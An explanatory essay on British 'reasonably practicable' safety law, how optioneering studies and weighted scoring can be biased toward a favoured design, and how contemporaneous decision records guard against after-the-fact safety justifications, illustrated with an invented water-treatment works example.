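# Optioneering and decision records made at the time as safeguards against retrospective safety justification

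## Reasonable practicability and justifications written after a design is fixed

In engineering, optioneering is a structured study that identifies, compares and selects among design options. A decision record states which options people considered, why they chose one, who made the choice and when. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), which regulates nuclear safety in Britain, expects companies that build or run hazardous plant to do such studies and keep such records. British law requires these companies to justify whatever risk they leave in place, but a company can write its justification long after it has settled the design. This problem arises in any field where designers fix the level of risk early and have few agreed standards to follow. Companies that train frontier AI models (general-purpose models at or near the most capable level of their time) are in much the same position.

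### The duty and the burden of proof

Section 2(1) of the *Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974* requires every employer to ensure the health, safety and welfare of its employees "so far as is reasonably practicable" (SFAIRP), and section 3(1) requires it to protect other people from the risks of its work. Engineers more often say "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the general regulator of workplace safety, tells its inspectors that the same tests apply to both phrases. A risk is ALARP once the cost of any further measure would be grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes. The dutyholder is the organisation that must reduce the risk to that level.

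In most criminal trials the prosecution must prove every part of its case, but under section 40 of the Act the accused must prove that it was not reasonably practicable to do more than they did. In February 1975 an MP, Mr Skeet, asked the government to move this burden back to the prosecution. The minister, Harold Walker, refused, replying that defendants "will already have considered as part of their statutory duty" what means are practicable (Hansard, *HC Deb 18 February 1975*, 1975). His defence of the rule assumes that defendants did this thinking before the trial and only have to present it.

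Parliament did not define "reasonably practicable" in the Act, and clear case law is scarce, as Elliott and Appleby complain in *Legislation and proportionality*, an SHP article for safety professionals. The leading authority is still a mining case that predates the Act by 25 years. Joseph Edwards, a colliery timberman, was walking along an underground road when part of its side fell and killed him. His widow sued the National Coal Board under the Coal Mines Act 1911, which required a mine owner to make the roof and sides of every travelling road secure unless the owner could prove that this was not reasonably practicable. Lord Justice Asquith compared the test to a pair of scales, with the risk on one side and the sacrifice needed to avert it, "whether in money, time or trouble", on the other. The owner escapes liability only by showing that the sacrifice is grossly disproportionate to the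 risk.

In *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), the Board argued that the side of the road had seemed strong, and that if it had to support this road it would have to support every road in every mine, at an unreasonable cost. The Court of Appeal rejected that comparison because only some roads needed support. According to CASCAIDr's *Edwards v National Coal Board* (2017), a legal-advice body's summary of the case, more than half of the existing roads already had support, and the Board's officials "had never applied their minds" to whether this road should have it too. So the Board lost, having relied in court on a cost argument that its officials had not weighed before the fall.

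Asquith added that the owner must make the computation before the accident. In *Marshall v Gotham* (1954), another roof-fall case, Lord Justice Jenkins similarly looked to the best assessment anyone could make immediately before the accident. This protects a dutyholder from hindsight, but it ties the assessment to the date of the accident, and a company may have settled its design many years earlier. A justification the company writes after fixing the design but before anyone is hurt therefore satisfies both judges' wording.

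### Gross disproportion as an inequality

Asquith's scales translate into a short formula. Let *C* be the cost of a safety measure to the dutyholder, *B* the value of the harm it would prevent, and *D* a disproportion factor greater than one. The dutyholder may refuse the measure only if

*C* > *D* × *B*

An ordinary cost-benefit analysis sets *D* at one and rejects any measure that costs more than its benefits are worth. Under the ALARP duty, the dutyholder must adopt the measure unless it can show gross disproportion, so a measure can cost several times its benefit and still be compulsory. HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"* gives the example of spending £1 million, which would be grossly disproportionate if it spared five staff bruised knees but obviously proportionate if it prevented an explosion capable of killing 150 people. Regulators hold all dutyholders to the same standard, regardless of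 whether they can afford the measure.

Analysts usually find *B* by multiplying the likelihood of an accident by the harm it would do, expressed in money. Suppose a new valve would cut the yearly chance of a release from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000, a release would do £100 million of harm, and the plant will run for 40 years. Without discounting, the valve prevents £3.6 million of expected harm. If the valve costs £20 million, the company may refuse it when the factor is 2, because the limit is then £7.2 million, but has to fit it when the factor is 10, because the limit is then £36 million.

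Much therefore depends on *D*, but no statute gives a figure for it and HSE has no algorithm for it. The commonly used numbers come from the public inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station, where John Locke, a former Director General of HSE, suggested a factor of up to 3 for risks to workers, about 2 for low risks to the public and about 10 for higher ones. ONR's *Regulating duties to reduce risks to ALARP*, the October 2025 issue of its guide for inspectors, repeats these figures and adds that there is no definitive legal guidance on what counts as gross. ONR's *Risk-informed regulatory decision-making* (2024) treats the factor of 10 as a starting point for high risks, after which inspectors judge case by case.

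The requirement that disproportion be "gross" has weaker legal support than the guidance suggests. *Baker v Quantum Clothing* (2011) concerned hearing loss among knitting-factory workers and was decided under an older statute, the Factories Act 1961, which has the same qualifying phrase. The Court of Appeal had held that only a "substantial disproportion" could excuse the employer. In the UK Supreme Court, Lord Mance called this an "unjustified gloss" on a test that is simply whether the employer did all that was reasonably practicable. His remark was not needed to decide the appeal, and other judges have been more receptive to the idea. *The Emergence of Cost-Benefit Balancing in English Negligence Law* (Gilles, 2002) finds that when English judges balance costs against benefits in negligence cases, they often require a precaution unless its costs are disproportionately greater than its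 benefits. HSE and ONR continue to apply gross disproportion, so a dutyholder who wants their agreement has to meet that test, even though a court might one day prefer a different one.

### Relevant good practice, and where it runs out

Most dutyholders never do this arithmetic. They follow relevant good practice, meaning controls that a regulator accepts as normally sufficient to meet the duty in similar circumstances. The most authoritative source is an Approved Code of Practice, which has a special status under the Act. Published regulatory guidance comes next, then other written standards, then the unwritten practices of an industry. "Good" here means good enough to satisfy the law, which may be well below the best existing practice. Relevant good practice has no legal basis of its own, and a dutyholder may use other measures if it can show that they control the risk at least as well.

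Good practice is a valuable check on self-serving arguments because someone outside the company wrote it. An inspector can compare the plant with the standard without relying much on the company's account of its own reasoning.

Novel technology removes that check, because without a body of similar cases there is little relevant good practice. ONR treats whatever exists as a starting point for a more detailed demonstration. HSE likewise tells inspectors to return to first principles when a technology is new, which means following good practice as far as it goes, asking whether more could be done, and comparing the risk with the sacrifice needed to reduce it. The regulator therefore relies most on the dutyholder's own comparison of options when it has the least to check that comparison against.

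### How a justification can follow the design

At a nuclear site the comparison ends up in the safety case, a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use. Licence Condition 23, one of 36 conditions attached to a nuclear site licence, requires the operator to produce an adequate one. No law explicitly demands a separate document to demonstrate ALARP, but ONR expects to find the evidence in the safety case, and it boils the demonstration down to two questions:

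- What more could be done to reduce the risk?
- Why shouldn't this be done?

A retrospective justification is a safety argument written to defend a design that has already been chosen. The question "Why shouldn't this be done?" is easy to use for this purpose, because someone who starts from the finished design can find a respectable reason to reject almost any alternative.

The estimates of cost and benefit are the obvious place to look for such a justification. Severe accidents are rare, so estimates of their likelihood rest on little experience. For the £20 million valve, with a factor of 10, halving the estimated accident frequencies cuts the benefit to £1.8 million and the limit to £18 million, so the company no longer has to fit the valve. It may be impossible to show that the lower frequencies are wrong. Costs can also be overstated. ONR warns against counting the whole cost of a shutdown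 as a cost of the safety measure if the shutdown would have happened anyway.

The result also depends on where the comparison starts. For a plant under construction, HSE wants dutyholders to start from an option already known to be reasonably practicable, such as existing good practice, and to test other options against it. For an existing plant, the starting point is the present situation. Once the company has built its design, any alternative must therefore improve on that design, and the cost of the alternative includes undoing the work.

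Above all, the author decides which measures to discuss, and only has to explain why a measure should not be taken if somebody has listed it.

In an invented example, a company is planning a water-treatment works. At an early meeting, an engineer proposes making the disinfectant on site in small batches, so that there would be no large tank of chlorine to leak. The project manager prefers the tank because a supplier can deliver it sooner. The others go along with this, and nobody records the discussion. Two years later, with the tank in place, the company hires a consultant to write its safety case. The consultant asks what more the company could do and lists gas detectors, a second isolation valve and a stronger enclosure. The company fits the detectors, and the consultant shows, correctly, that the cost of the valve and the enclosure would be grossly disproportionate to the reduction in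 risk. The safety case does not mention batch production because the consultant has never heard of the proposal.

Suppose the consultant had thought of batch production independently, and that it would have cost an extra £2 million at the time of the meeting but would cost £12 million now because the company must also remove the tank. If the safety benefit is worth £1 million and the disproportion factor is 10, the company must spend up to £10 million. It was therefore required to adopt batch production at the time of the meeting, but two years later it can refuse using accurate figures. An inspector could not tell from the finished document that the real reason was a delivery date.

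One can object that this hardly matters. If a design is ALARP, an argument written late is as sound as one written early, and the test in section 40 is what was practicable, not what anyone was thinking. HSE also judges a proposed design partly by what its staff know of other possible designs, and it can reject a safety case or ask for a different option. An inspector familiar with water treatment might well have asked about batch production without prompting.

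The objection is reasonable for familiar plant, but it weakens as the plant becomes more unusual, because the inspector knows fewer alternatives and depends on the company to disclose them. HSE also treats the original reason for choosing a design as relevant to what was reasonably practicable, and may have to accept a more dangerous process if no other process will make the product. If nobody recorded the reason at the time, the company can supply a more convincing one later.

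Companies have some incentive to leave things unrecorded. In the knitting-factory litigation, the work studies department of one employer, Pretty Polly, had written a memorandum in December 1982 that tabulated the hearing damage to expect at noise levels below the official limit of 90 decibels. The trial judge relied partly on such papers to find that the company understood the risk by the start of 1983, and held it in breach of duty from 1985. The UK Supreme Court restored that finding. Employers that showed no sign of having studied the question were not in breach before 1990. The law had reasons to expect more of employers who knew more, but a company lawyer could conclude that it is safer not to write such memoranda.

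Regulators cannot count on companies to volunteer their original reasoning. British nuclear practice offers three safeguards. In optioneering, the company must identify the alternatives and compare them, starting with the safest, while it can still choose any of them. A contemporaneous decision record, written when the company makes the decision and never silently altered afterwards, preserves the rejected options and the reasons for rejecting them. A hold point stops work until a named person or body agrees that it can continue. This allows a review before the design freeze, after which changes must go through formal change control.

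## How an optioneering study works

ONR considers an optioneering study particularly important where risks are novel or complex, where no relevant good practice applies, and at the successive design stages of a major project. The larger the risk, the more thorough ONR expects the study to be. Stephens and Round (2017) point out in *Integrating ALARP and Inherent Safety into Fast-Track Design* that a claim to have reached ALARP implies that engineers chose the safest reasonably practicable option in every relevant design decision. They add that many engineering projects may have no evidence of this.

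### The nine steps

Appendix 3 of ONR's ALARP guide shows a nine-step process that inspectors can treat as relevant good practice. The process is only indicative, so a company may organise its study differently. ONR does little more than name the steps, and many of the entries below are inferred from how such studies usually run.

| Step | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Define the problem | The need for the plant or change, and the hazards it brings | A statement of the decision to make |
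| 2. Identify stakeholders | The people whom the decision affects, and those who must approve it | A list of whom to consult, and when |
| 3. Establish the study team | The disciplines that the problem touches | A named team |
| 4. Identify requirements and constraints | Law, regulation, site conditions, budget, dates | Tests that every option must pass |
| 5. Identify options | Established standards, past experience, new ideas | A long list, usually cut to a shortlist |
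| 6. Select factors | Health and safety, environmental and other considerations | Criteria, with weights if the team uses them |
| 7. Evaluate options | The shortlist, the criteria and the evidence on each option | A comparison or ranking |
| 8. Produce the study report | The comparison and the reasoning behind it | A report, usually with a recommendation |
| 9. Record the decision and rationale | The report and the stakeholders' views | One or more chosen options, or none |

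If the stakeholders reject every option, the team goes back to step 4 and looks again at the requirements. On a major project, the team will repeat the process anyway as the design matures.

Someone who already favours one option can bias the study towards it at any of the nine steps. Little published evidence shows how often this happens, so most of the abuses described here are ones the process makes possible, not documented cases. The example is again the invented water-treatment works, which must choose between batch production and a large chlorine tank.

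### Setting up the study

The wording of the problem can settle the answer. If a team asks "How should we store the chlorine safely?", it rules out batch production before listing any options, even if it then carries out the other eight steps perfectly. Asking "How should we disinfect the water?" keeps both proposals open.

Step 1 also determines how much study the problem gets. NOPSEMA's *ALARP Guidance Note* (2022), from Australia's offshore petroleum regulator, describes a British industry framework that sorts decisions into three types. Type A covers familiar work, where good practice largely settles the decision. Type B involves some departure from standard practice and needs an engineering risk assessment. Type C covers novel designs and serious uncertainty, and calls for precaution. NOPSEMA warns that people can interpret the framework very subjectively. A manager could therefore avoid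 most of the study by classing a novel plant as type A.

Stakeholders may include regulators, neighbours and the people who will run the plant. EFCOG, a group of contractors to the US Department of Energy, recommends involving them partly because they help to identify options that practitioners may miss. Leaving them out can therefore shorten the list of options as well as remove critics.

An organiser can also consult stakeholders too late. *A Good Decision Is Based On Information, Not On Numbers* (Cassidy, Paulley and colleagues, 2017) describes option studies for Britain's low-level radioactive waste in which stakeholders attend two workshops, one to agree the scope and one to challenge the results. In principle the team can redo its screening or assessment after the second workshop, but this had not happened in any of the current series of studies. Perhaps the first workshop had already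 dealt with the serious disagreements. It may also be hard to overturn a finished assessment.

The danger at step 3 is a team drawn from one discipline. Tank engineers will tend to propose steel tanks, double-walled tanks and buried tanks, though they may do so in good faith. ONR's *Design Safety Assurance* (2023), another guide for inspectors, warns that grouping engineers by discipline can discourage communication within a project and produce a "silo" mentality, although such groups are good at sharing knowledge and verifying designs. ONR wants some form of interdisciplinary check, engineers who understand the whole system, and operators and maintenance staff involved as early as possible. The waste studies use outside contractors to limit the influence of opinions already held in the programme's own office, but the contractors are not fully independent because that office hires them.

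Constraints save the team from studying options that it could never adopt, but they also make it easy to rule out a rival to the favoured option. If "the works must open by March" is a legal deadline, the team may have to rule out batch production. If March is only the manager's preference, it belongs among the criteria at step 6, where the team can weigh it against safety. A constraint can also count against the favoured option. In *Policy and guidance on reducing risks as low as reasonably practicable*, HSE expects a new installation to carry no more risk than the best of existing practice for comparable functions. If the team lists this as a constraint at step 4, the favoured option could fail it.

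### Listing and screening the options

A long list of options may contain no real alternative to the preferred design. The project manager might offer the large tank, the same tank in a worse location, and two tanks where one would do. NOPSEMA tells operators that a safety case should not simply focus on "selling" the chosen design. Its example is an engine room with a carbon dioxide fire-suppression system. The gas puts out fires but can suffocate people, so the operator must explain why it did not choose an alternative such as high-pressure water mist. Comparing three suppliers of carbon dioxide systems would not explain that choice.

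The team then has to shorten the list because it cannot study every option in depth. NOPSEMA accepts that analysing a measure in detail would be inefficient if its cost makes it impracticable. But the team screens options when it knows least about them, which disadvantages unfamiliar options most. A prudent-sounding requirement for "technology already proven at British waterworks" would eliminate almost anything new.

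Cassidy and colleagues try to prevent this by first listing as many options as possible, whether or not the technology is mature or has been used at a nuclear site. The team then passes or fails each option on its legal, technical, financial and social credibility. It records its reasons and notes when an option fails now but might deserve further research. The procedure seems sensible, though the paper is by the people who run it and reports no measurement of whether it reduced bias.

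The US Department of Energy piloted its method for screening nuclear fuel cycles, partly to find improvements before a formal screening planned for 2013. A pilot can show that a criterion eliminates too many options. But if the team runs the pilot on the real options, it also learns which ones the method favours before it has finished adjusting the method. The American analysts did use their pilot to identify fuel cycles that might not be worth pursuing.

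Partial and combined options are easy to forget, and ONR expects companies to consider both. If the water company shows that making all its disinfectant on site would be too expensive, it might still make half on site and keep a much smaller tank. It should also check whether it can adopt more than one option. HSE's *HID's approach to ALARP decisions*, a since-withdrawn circular for inspectors of hazardous installations, required companies to implement every option, or combination of options, that was reasonably practicable. A company that treats gas detectors and a second isolation valve as alternatives will fit only one of them, even if it could reasonably fit both.

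A company can also combine options over time. ONR notes that a quick, simple measure can sometimes reduce the risk early while the company works on a fuller solution. If the study compares the options only as they would be once finished, the company is likely to reject the quick measure.

### Criteria, evidence and the report

Optioneering is a common project-management technique, and ONR warns that it often focuses on cost, functionality and programme (the schedule) rather than safety. Adding a safety criterion may not be enough. The water company could list delivery date, ease of installation and familiarity to suppliers as separate criteria. The large tank would score well on all three for much the same reason, so that advantage would be counted three times and safety only once.

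Another trick is to count only some of the risk. HSE wants the comparison to cover the whole life of the plant, from construction to decommissioning, and accepts that a company may have to trade off risks between stages to find the safest solution overall. Risks can also move from one group to another. The withdrawn HSE circular gives the example of a site replacing bulk storage of a hazardous substance with drums. People off site are safer, but the workers who change the drums face more danger. Leaving one group out of the study can make either arrangement look better.

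At step 7 the team needs estimates. Miller (2019), in *Constructing a Legally Sound Demonstration of ALARP*, argues that people can easily manipulate the results of numerical risk models because nobody can check them properly, and that confirmation bias then leads users to accept whatever number suits their purpose. He cites an exercise sponsored by HSE in which different consultants' risk predictions varied by a factor of 10,000. Miller rejects nearly all numerical prediction of major accidents and would rely on reasoned argument instead. Reasoned argument also leaves plenty of room for bias, but if risk estimates vary by anything like a factor of 10,000, a company could change the ranking of options by its choice of consultant.

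Studying some options in more detail than others is a less obvious way to distort the evidence. If the favourite has a supplier's quotation and the alternative has a rough estimate with a large contingency, the alternative will look expensive, even though the company has not lied and could probably defend both figures.

If the report at step 8 gives only a ranking, readers can't tell whether a small change in one estimate would have produced a different winner. The Nuclear Decommissioning Authority (NDA), which is responsible for cleaning up Britain's earliest nuclear sites, asks for a sensitivity analysis to guard against this. Its *Determining the timing and pace of decommissioning* (2023) tells site companies to work out how changes would affect the chosen option.

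The loop from step 9 back to step 4 can also be abused. A manager whose preferred option loses can persuade the others to reject every option, relax the requirement that counted against the preferred one, and run the study again. If the company keeps only the final report, an outsider cannot tell this from honest revision.

### Safest-first selection

HSE recommends a procedure for choosing among options that gives safety priority from the start. Written as an algorithm, it runs as follows:

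1. List the practicable options, from the safest to the least safe.
2. Take the safest option still on the list.
3. Choose it and stop, unless the dutyholder can show that it is not reasonably practicable.
4. If the dutyholder can show this, strike the option off and return to step 2.

The result is the lowest-risk option that is reasonably practicable. Anyone who wants to move down the list has to justify each move, which mirrors the legal burden of proof. The company doesn't have to argue against options below the one it stops at. HSE adds that the procedure is good at showing step changes in risk or sacrifice. If moving from the first option to the second saves a lot of money and adds hardly any risk, while moving to the third saves little and adds a lot of risk, the second is probably the right choice.

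A company can instead start with an existing design and test additions to it. EDF Energy's *Review of possible design modifications to confirm design meets ALARP principle*, part of the safety report for the UK EPR reactor, compares the benefit of each additional option with its cost and difficulty. This approach can find worthwhile improvements but is unlikely to lead to a fundamentally different design.

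Safest-first selection also has weaknesses. It covers only the options on the list, so it cannot correct mistakes made in step 5. The word "practicable" in the first line lets a company drop an option without testing it for gross disproportion. The options may also have no obvious order of safety, as with the bulk store and the drums. The team then has to use judgement to combine the risks to different people before it can start.

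### Weighted scoring

ONR's guide also says that a good process should evaluate options using weighted safety and performance criteria. Usually, the team scores each option on each criterion, multiplies each score by the criterion's weight, and adds up the results. It then chooses the option with the highest total.

Suppose the water company has three options and scores them out of 10, where a higher score is always better, so that a 9 for cost means cheap:

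| Option | Safety | Cost | Programme |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. Batch production on site | 9 | 3 | 3 |
| B. Small tank, frequent deliveries | 6 | 7 | 8 |
| C. Large tank | 3 | 9 | 9 |

Let safety have weight *w*, and let cost and programme share the rest equally, so that each has weight (1 − *w*)/2. The totals are:

A = 9*w* + 3(1 − *w*) = 3 + 6*w*

B = 6*w* + 7.5(1 − *w*) = 7.5 − 1.5*w*

C = 3*w* + 9(1 − *w*) = 9 − 6*w*

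B and C tie when 7.5 − 1.5*w* = 9 − 6*w*, which gives *w* = 1/3. A and B tie when 3 + 6*w* = 7.5 − 1.5*w*, which gives *w* = 0.6. So C scores highest when *w* is below 1/3, B between 1/3 and 0.6, and A above 0.6.

Safety weights of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7 would all sound reasonable, but each produces a different winner. Someone who has seen the scores can therefore choose the winner by choosing the weight, without changing the scores. Equal weights, which look neutral, tie B and C on 7 points, so the slightest adjustment to the weights decides between them.

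The team should therefore fix the weights before it scores anything. Cassidy and colleagues likewise settle the criteria, and the protocol for applying them, before the assessment begins. NOPSEMA defines a systematic process as one that followed "a fixed and pre-established scope". Fixing the weights first only partly protects the result, because the project manager already knows that a tank is quick and cheap, and can argue for a low safety weight before anyone has written down a score. It helps if the report also gives the range of weights over which each option ranks first. The company would then have to state that the large tank ranks first only if safety counts for less than a third of the total.

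Adding a weak option to a scoring system can change which of the other options wins. Suppose the team rescales every criterion so that the best option gets 10 and the worst gets 0, and gives safety a weight of 0.4. B then beats C by 6.5 to 6. The team then adds option D, a large tank with no leak protection, which originally scores 0 for safety and 9 for both cost and programme. Nobody would choose D, because C is just as cheap and quick and is safer. But D is now the worst option for safety, so C's rescaled safety score rises from 0 to 3.3, while B's rises only from 5 to 6.7. C now wins by 7.3 to 7.2. To prevent this, the team would have had to fix the scales in advance as well as the weights.

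Weighted scoring still has considerable advantages. EPRI, an American electricity research institute, found that managers' existing methods for ranking proposed projects at nuclear plants were perhaps overly influenced by the advocacy of individual managers, and proposed a structured ranking procedure to correct this. Analysts at the Amarillo National Resource Center for Plutonium compared ways of dealing with American plutonium using multiattribute utility theory, a more formal relative of weighted scoring, which let them systematically combine technical, economic, schedule, environmental and non-proliferation results. If the weights are published, an outsider can also redo the calculation and see what would change the result.

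Cassidy and colleagues nonetheless avoid numbers. They list each option's strengths, weaknesses and neutral aspects, so that people discuss the evidence instead of arguing over arbitrary scales. But each participant may still be applying weights privately, where nobody can inspect them. Scores can also become less useful over time. After it was set up in 2005, the NDA developed a mathematical model to help decide which facilities to decommission first. Most of the remaining facilities have comparable risks, so the scores no longer separate them well. The NDA has replaced the model with a broader appraisal of options that considers factors such as the condition of the buildings.

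### Where the two methods conflict

Weighted scoring and the gross disproportion test give different answers whenever a safer option is reasonably practicable but has a lower total score. In a weighted sum, points on one criterion make up for points on another. If safety has a weight of 0.4 and cost a weight of 0.3, four points for cost cancel out three points for safety. The gross disproportion test does not permit this even exchange.

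Safest-first selection requires estimates of actual costs and risks rather than scores, because safety scores of 9 and 6 do not show how much harm the difference represents. At the time of the early meeting, batch production would have cost £2 million more than the large tank and prevented £1 million of harm. Suppose the small tank would have cost £0.4 million more than the large one and prevented £0.5 million of harm. With a disproportion factor of 10, batch production (option A) is still compulsory, so the procedure stops at this first option. Weighted scoring selects A only if safety has more than 60% of the weight.

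A lower factor makes the answer less clear, because HSE's description of the procedure does not specify what the company should compare the safest option with. Suppose the factor is 3. Batch production costs £2 million more than the large tank, which is within the limit of £3 million, so the company must adopt it. Compared with the small tank, batch production costs £1.6 million more and prevents a further £0.5 million of harm. The limit is then £1.5 million, so the company can refuse batch production and build the small tank. Under the withdrawn HSE circular, inspectors were to judge every option against the same baseline, which would favour batch production if that baseline is the large tank. HSE's interest in step changes between options suggests comparing batch production with the small tank. Whoever runs the study should choose the comparison in advance, for the same reason that they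 should set the weights in advance. The company cannot justify the large tank on either comparison, although weighted scoring would select it at any safety weight below a third.

ONR does not discuss the conflict directly, but it says the chosen option should be the safest option, or combination of options, that is reasonably practicable. A company that passes over such an option cannot justify its choice by pointing to a high total score. The nuclear industry's own guidance on radioactive waste has the same priority, and Nuclear Engineering International describes its rules as "biased more toward protection than costs". Weighted scoring is probably most useful for choosing between options that are about equally safe, or for finding which estimates need more work.

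### How fine the comparison should be

A company could follow all this advice but apply it to the wrong decisions. ONR warns that "microscopic level optioneering can be harmful", because it may not find the best overall design with a practical amount of effort. Similarly, ONR doubts that it helps to justify parts of a design separately against the ALARP criteria, because the overall risk is what matters.

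NOPSEMA gives an example of decisions taken in a good order. The designers of a floating oil production vessel first compared a conventional pump room with deep-well pumps in each crude oil tank. They chose the deep-well pumps because pump seals tend to leak, and a leak in an enclosed room creates a serious fire and gas risk. They then compared hydraulic with electric drives and chose electric, because the benefit of exposing fewer people to danger outweighed the greater chance of ignition. If they had started by looking for a better seal, they might have kept the pump room and made only small improvements to it.

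ONR concludes that managers should control optioneering during detailed design so that work can move forward without excessive challenge at each step. This is reasonable, since a project that reopened every choice would never finish, but it also means that a poor early choice gets less scrutiny as time goes on. The water company needs its widest list of options and most varied team when it compares batch production with the tank, because most of the risk is already in the design by the time engineers are comparing valves for the tank.

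## What a decision record contains and what makes it contemporaneous

An optioneering study ends with a record of the decision and the reasons for it, but British law leaves this step largely to the company. HSE tells its inspectors that there is no explicit general duty to record the range of options considered, but that a company could hardly show that its risks are ALARP without referring to the options it discarded. A company that doesn't record its options may therefore be unable to prove its case to an inspector or a court.

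### Duties to keep records

Some narrower duties do require written records. Regulation 3 of the Management of Health and Safety at Work Regulations 1999 requires employers with five or more employees to record the significant findings of their risk assessment and any group of employees it identifies as especially at risk. The duty to record does not mention rejected alternatives. The owner of the invented water-treatment works could write that a chlorine leak would endanger its operators and list the gas detectors, without mentioning batch production.

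Nuclear operators must keep more records. Licence Condition 6, in ONR's *Licence condition handbook* (2017), requires them to make adequate records to demonstrate that they comply with their licence, keep these for 30 years unless ONR approves another period, and give ONR copies of any it specifies. Neither this condition nor Condition 23, which requires the safety case, mentions options. But in its guidance for inspectors, ONR expects companies to document clearly all the options they considered and to justify their selection criteria, so the two conditions together come close to requiring a record of options.

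Neither condition says when the operator must write the record. Other conditions are much more exact about timing and reasons. Condition 28 requires a qualified person to sign and date a full report of every examination, inspection, maintenance job or test "forthwith upon completion". Condition 13 requires each operator to have a nuclear safety committee of at least seven members, at least one of them independent of its operations. The operator must send ONR a full record of each meeting within 14 days, and if it intends to reject the committee's advice, it must tell ONR why. An operator must therefore report on a routine valve test at once, but no condition sets a deadline for recording why it chose that kind of valve.

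Operators also have a practical reason to keep records, apart from proving compliance. ONR expects every nuclear operator to have a design authority, the part of the organisation that understands the design and approves or rejects changes to it throughout the plant's life. According to ONR's *Design Authority Capability* (2025), this body needs at least "a detailed understanding of why the design is as it is", including the assumptions behind it. By the time anyone asks, the original designers may have retired, and their firm may have merged or become insolvent. If nobody recorded why a pipe takes an odd route, a later engineer can't tell whether straightening it would be dangerous.

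### What goes into the record

Stephens and Round give a template for an "ALARP Decisions Register", a seven-column table with one row for each design decision that involves safety. One of their examples is the choice of a fluid to capture waste heat from power generation for use in a hydrocarbon plant. They do not print the row for this decision or name the chosen fluid, so the row below is a reconstruction with an invented reference number and action.

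| Column | Entry |
|---|---|
| Reference number | 17 |
| ALARP topic | Selection of the heating medium |
| Source reference | The report of the heating-medium study |
| Options considered | Steam, pressurised water, synthetic oils, mineral oils, silicone fluids, glycols |
| Summary of ALARP argument | How the options compare on system pressure, leakage to or from the process, corrosion, toxicity and flammability, and why the chosen fluid is the safest that is reasonably practicable |
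| Decision reached | The chosen fluid |
| Actions raised | Check the corrosion allowance during detailed design |

The fifth column is the hardest to fill in. Water has to be under pressure to stay liquid at high temperatures, but it doesn't burn. Many oils can run hot at much lower pressure, but a leak may catch fire. The engineers must explain why one of these dangers matters less than the other at this plant. If the explanation needs a long analysis, they put it in an appendix to keep the register short.

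A conventional risk assessment might never have covered the fluid. Such an assessment needs a detailed process design, which engineers cannot produce until they have chosen the fluid. By then, the fire and explosion risks of the hydrocarbons would probably overshadow the fluid's hazards. Recording the decision when the engineers made it brought the fluid's hazards into the safety case.

Stephens and Round also limit how much work each entry takes. Engineers estimate costs and risks only as precisely as they need to tell the options apart, and ignore whatever all the options have in common. If the options hardly differ in cost, engineers choose the safer one. If the options hardly differ in safety, engineers choose on other grounds and don't need an ALARP assessment. The last rule saves a lot of paperwork, but it also lets someone keep a decision out of the register just by saying that the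 safety difference is negligible.

The template has no column for the author or the date. The source reference may lead to a signed and dated report, but the register alone would not show whether a row was written in the project's second week or its last. A company that wants to rule out retrospective justification should add at least four fields: who made the decision, who approved it, when, and which earlier entry it replaces. A dated cost estimate for each rejected option would also help, since only that would show that batch production was much cheaper at the time of the early meeting.

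A hazard log lists what could go wrong and what controls it, so it does not replace a decision record, though engineers sometimes assume it does. ONR, which calls it a hazard schedule, wants companies to treat it as a live document and to track every safeguard through to completion. The water company's log would list a chlorine leak and the gas detectors. It would not list batch production, which is a way of avoiding the tank, because the log starts from the plant that the company has decided to build. Stephens and Round kept a separate hazard register for the formal risk assessment, although the two overlapped.

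Software developers have a closer equivalent, the architecture decision record. In 2011 the programmer Michael Nygard proposed in a blog post, *Documenting Architecture Decisions*, that teams write a page or two about each significant choice in a program's structure. Each record has a title, a context, a decision, a status and a list of consequences, including the unwelcome ones. Like ONR, Nygard was worried about newcomers, in his case developers who are puzzled by a past decision and have to blindly accept or change it.

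| | Hazard log | ALARP Decisions Register | Architecture decision record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each entry covers | A hazard | A design choice that affects safety | A significant choice in the structure of software |
| Question it answers | How is this hazard controlled? | Why is this the safest reasonably practicable option? | Why is the program built this way? |
| Rejected options | Usually absent | Have their own column | Have no heading of their own in Nygard's format |
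| When something changes | The team updates the entry | The template has no rule | The team writes a new record and marks the old one as superseded |

The last row of the table matters most for retrospective justification. Updating a hazard log makes sense because its readers want to know the present state of the plant, but updating a decision record in the same way destroys the evidence of what the team thought before. Nygard's rule keeps the old decision in place, with a pointer to its replacement. However, his format is weaker than the register on rejected options, because an author can omit them without leaving a visible gap. Some later templates add a heading for them. A good safety record would combine the register's list of options with Nygard's rule about replacement.

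### Signs that a record dates from the decision

Medicines regulators have dealt with a similar problem for years, because a laboratory can invent a missing test result as easily as an engineering firm can invent a missing reason. *Good manufacturing practice (GMP) data integrity* (2015), from the inspectorate of Britain's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), recommends the acronym ALCOA, which stands for attributable, legible, contemporaneous, original and accurate. It says that recent high-profile cases involved falsified analytical data, but that inspectors find weaknesses well beyond laboratories and computer systems. The MHRA's *Guidance on GxP data integrity* (2018) covers everything from laboratory studies to the distribution of medicines and responds to failures that inspectors had found, many of which led to regulatory action.

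Pharmastate Academy's *Data Integrity*, an industry training page, defines contemporaneous data as "data recorded at the time they are generated or observed". This definition works well for a laboratory balance, which shows a weight at a particular moment, but it is harder to apply to a design decision, which may take weeks. The engineers lean towards one option, a supplier sends a price, a manager hints at a preference, and eventually a committee approves the option everyone already expects.

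A company therefore has to define the time of a decision before it can say whether a record is contemporaneous. One reasonable rule is that the record must exist before anyone acts on the decision. The water company would have to finish its record before it ordered the tank. A stricter rule would require several records, with the list of options dated before the comparison and the criteria and weights before the scores. Researchers follow the same principle when they register a clinical trial and state what they will measure before they see the results.

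The other ALCOA properties carry over to design decisions. MHRA's *Data Integrity Definitions and Guidance* (2015), since withdrawn, required data to be attributable to the person who generated them, legible and permanent, and kept as the original or a true copy. An approved procedure had to describe how one person could write on behalf of another. Design teams routinely rely on scribes, since the person who takes the minutes is rarely the one who made the decision.

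ONR's *Management of records* (2025) similarly calls it essential that people who enter data in nuclear records know first-hand where the information came from. A register entry by the engineer who chose the fluid is therefore better evidence than one by a safety specialist who heard about the choice later. ONR describes three roles for checking a design: an originator, a checker and an approver. It warns that extra tiers may dilute individual responsibility, so a record with ten signatures may be worse than one with three.

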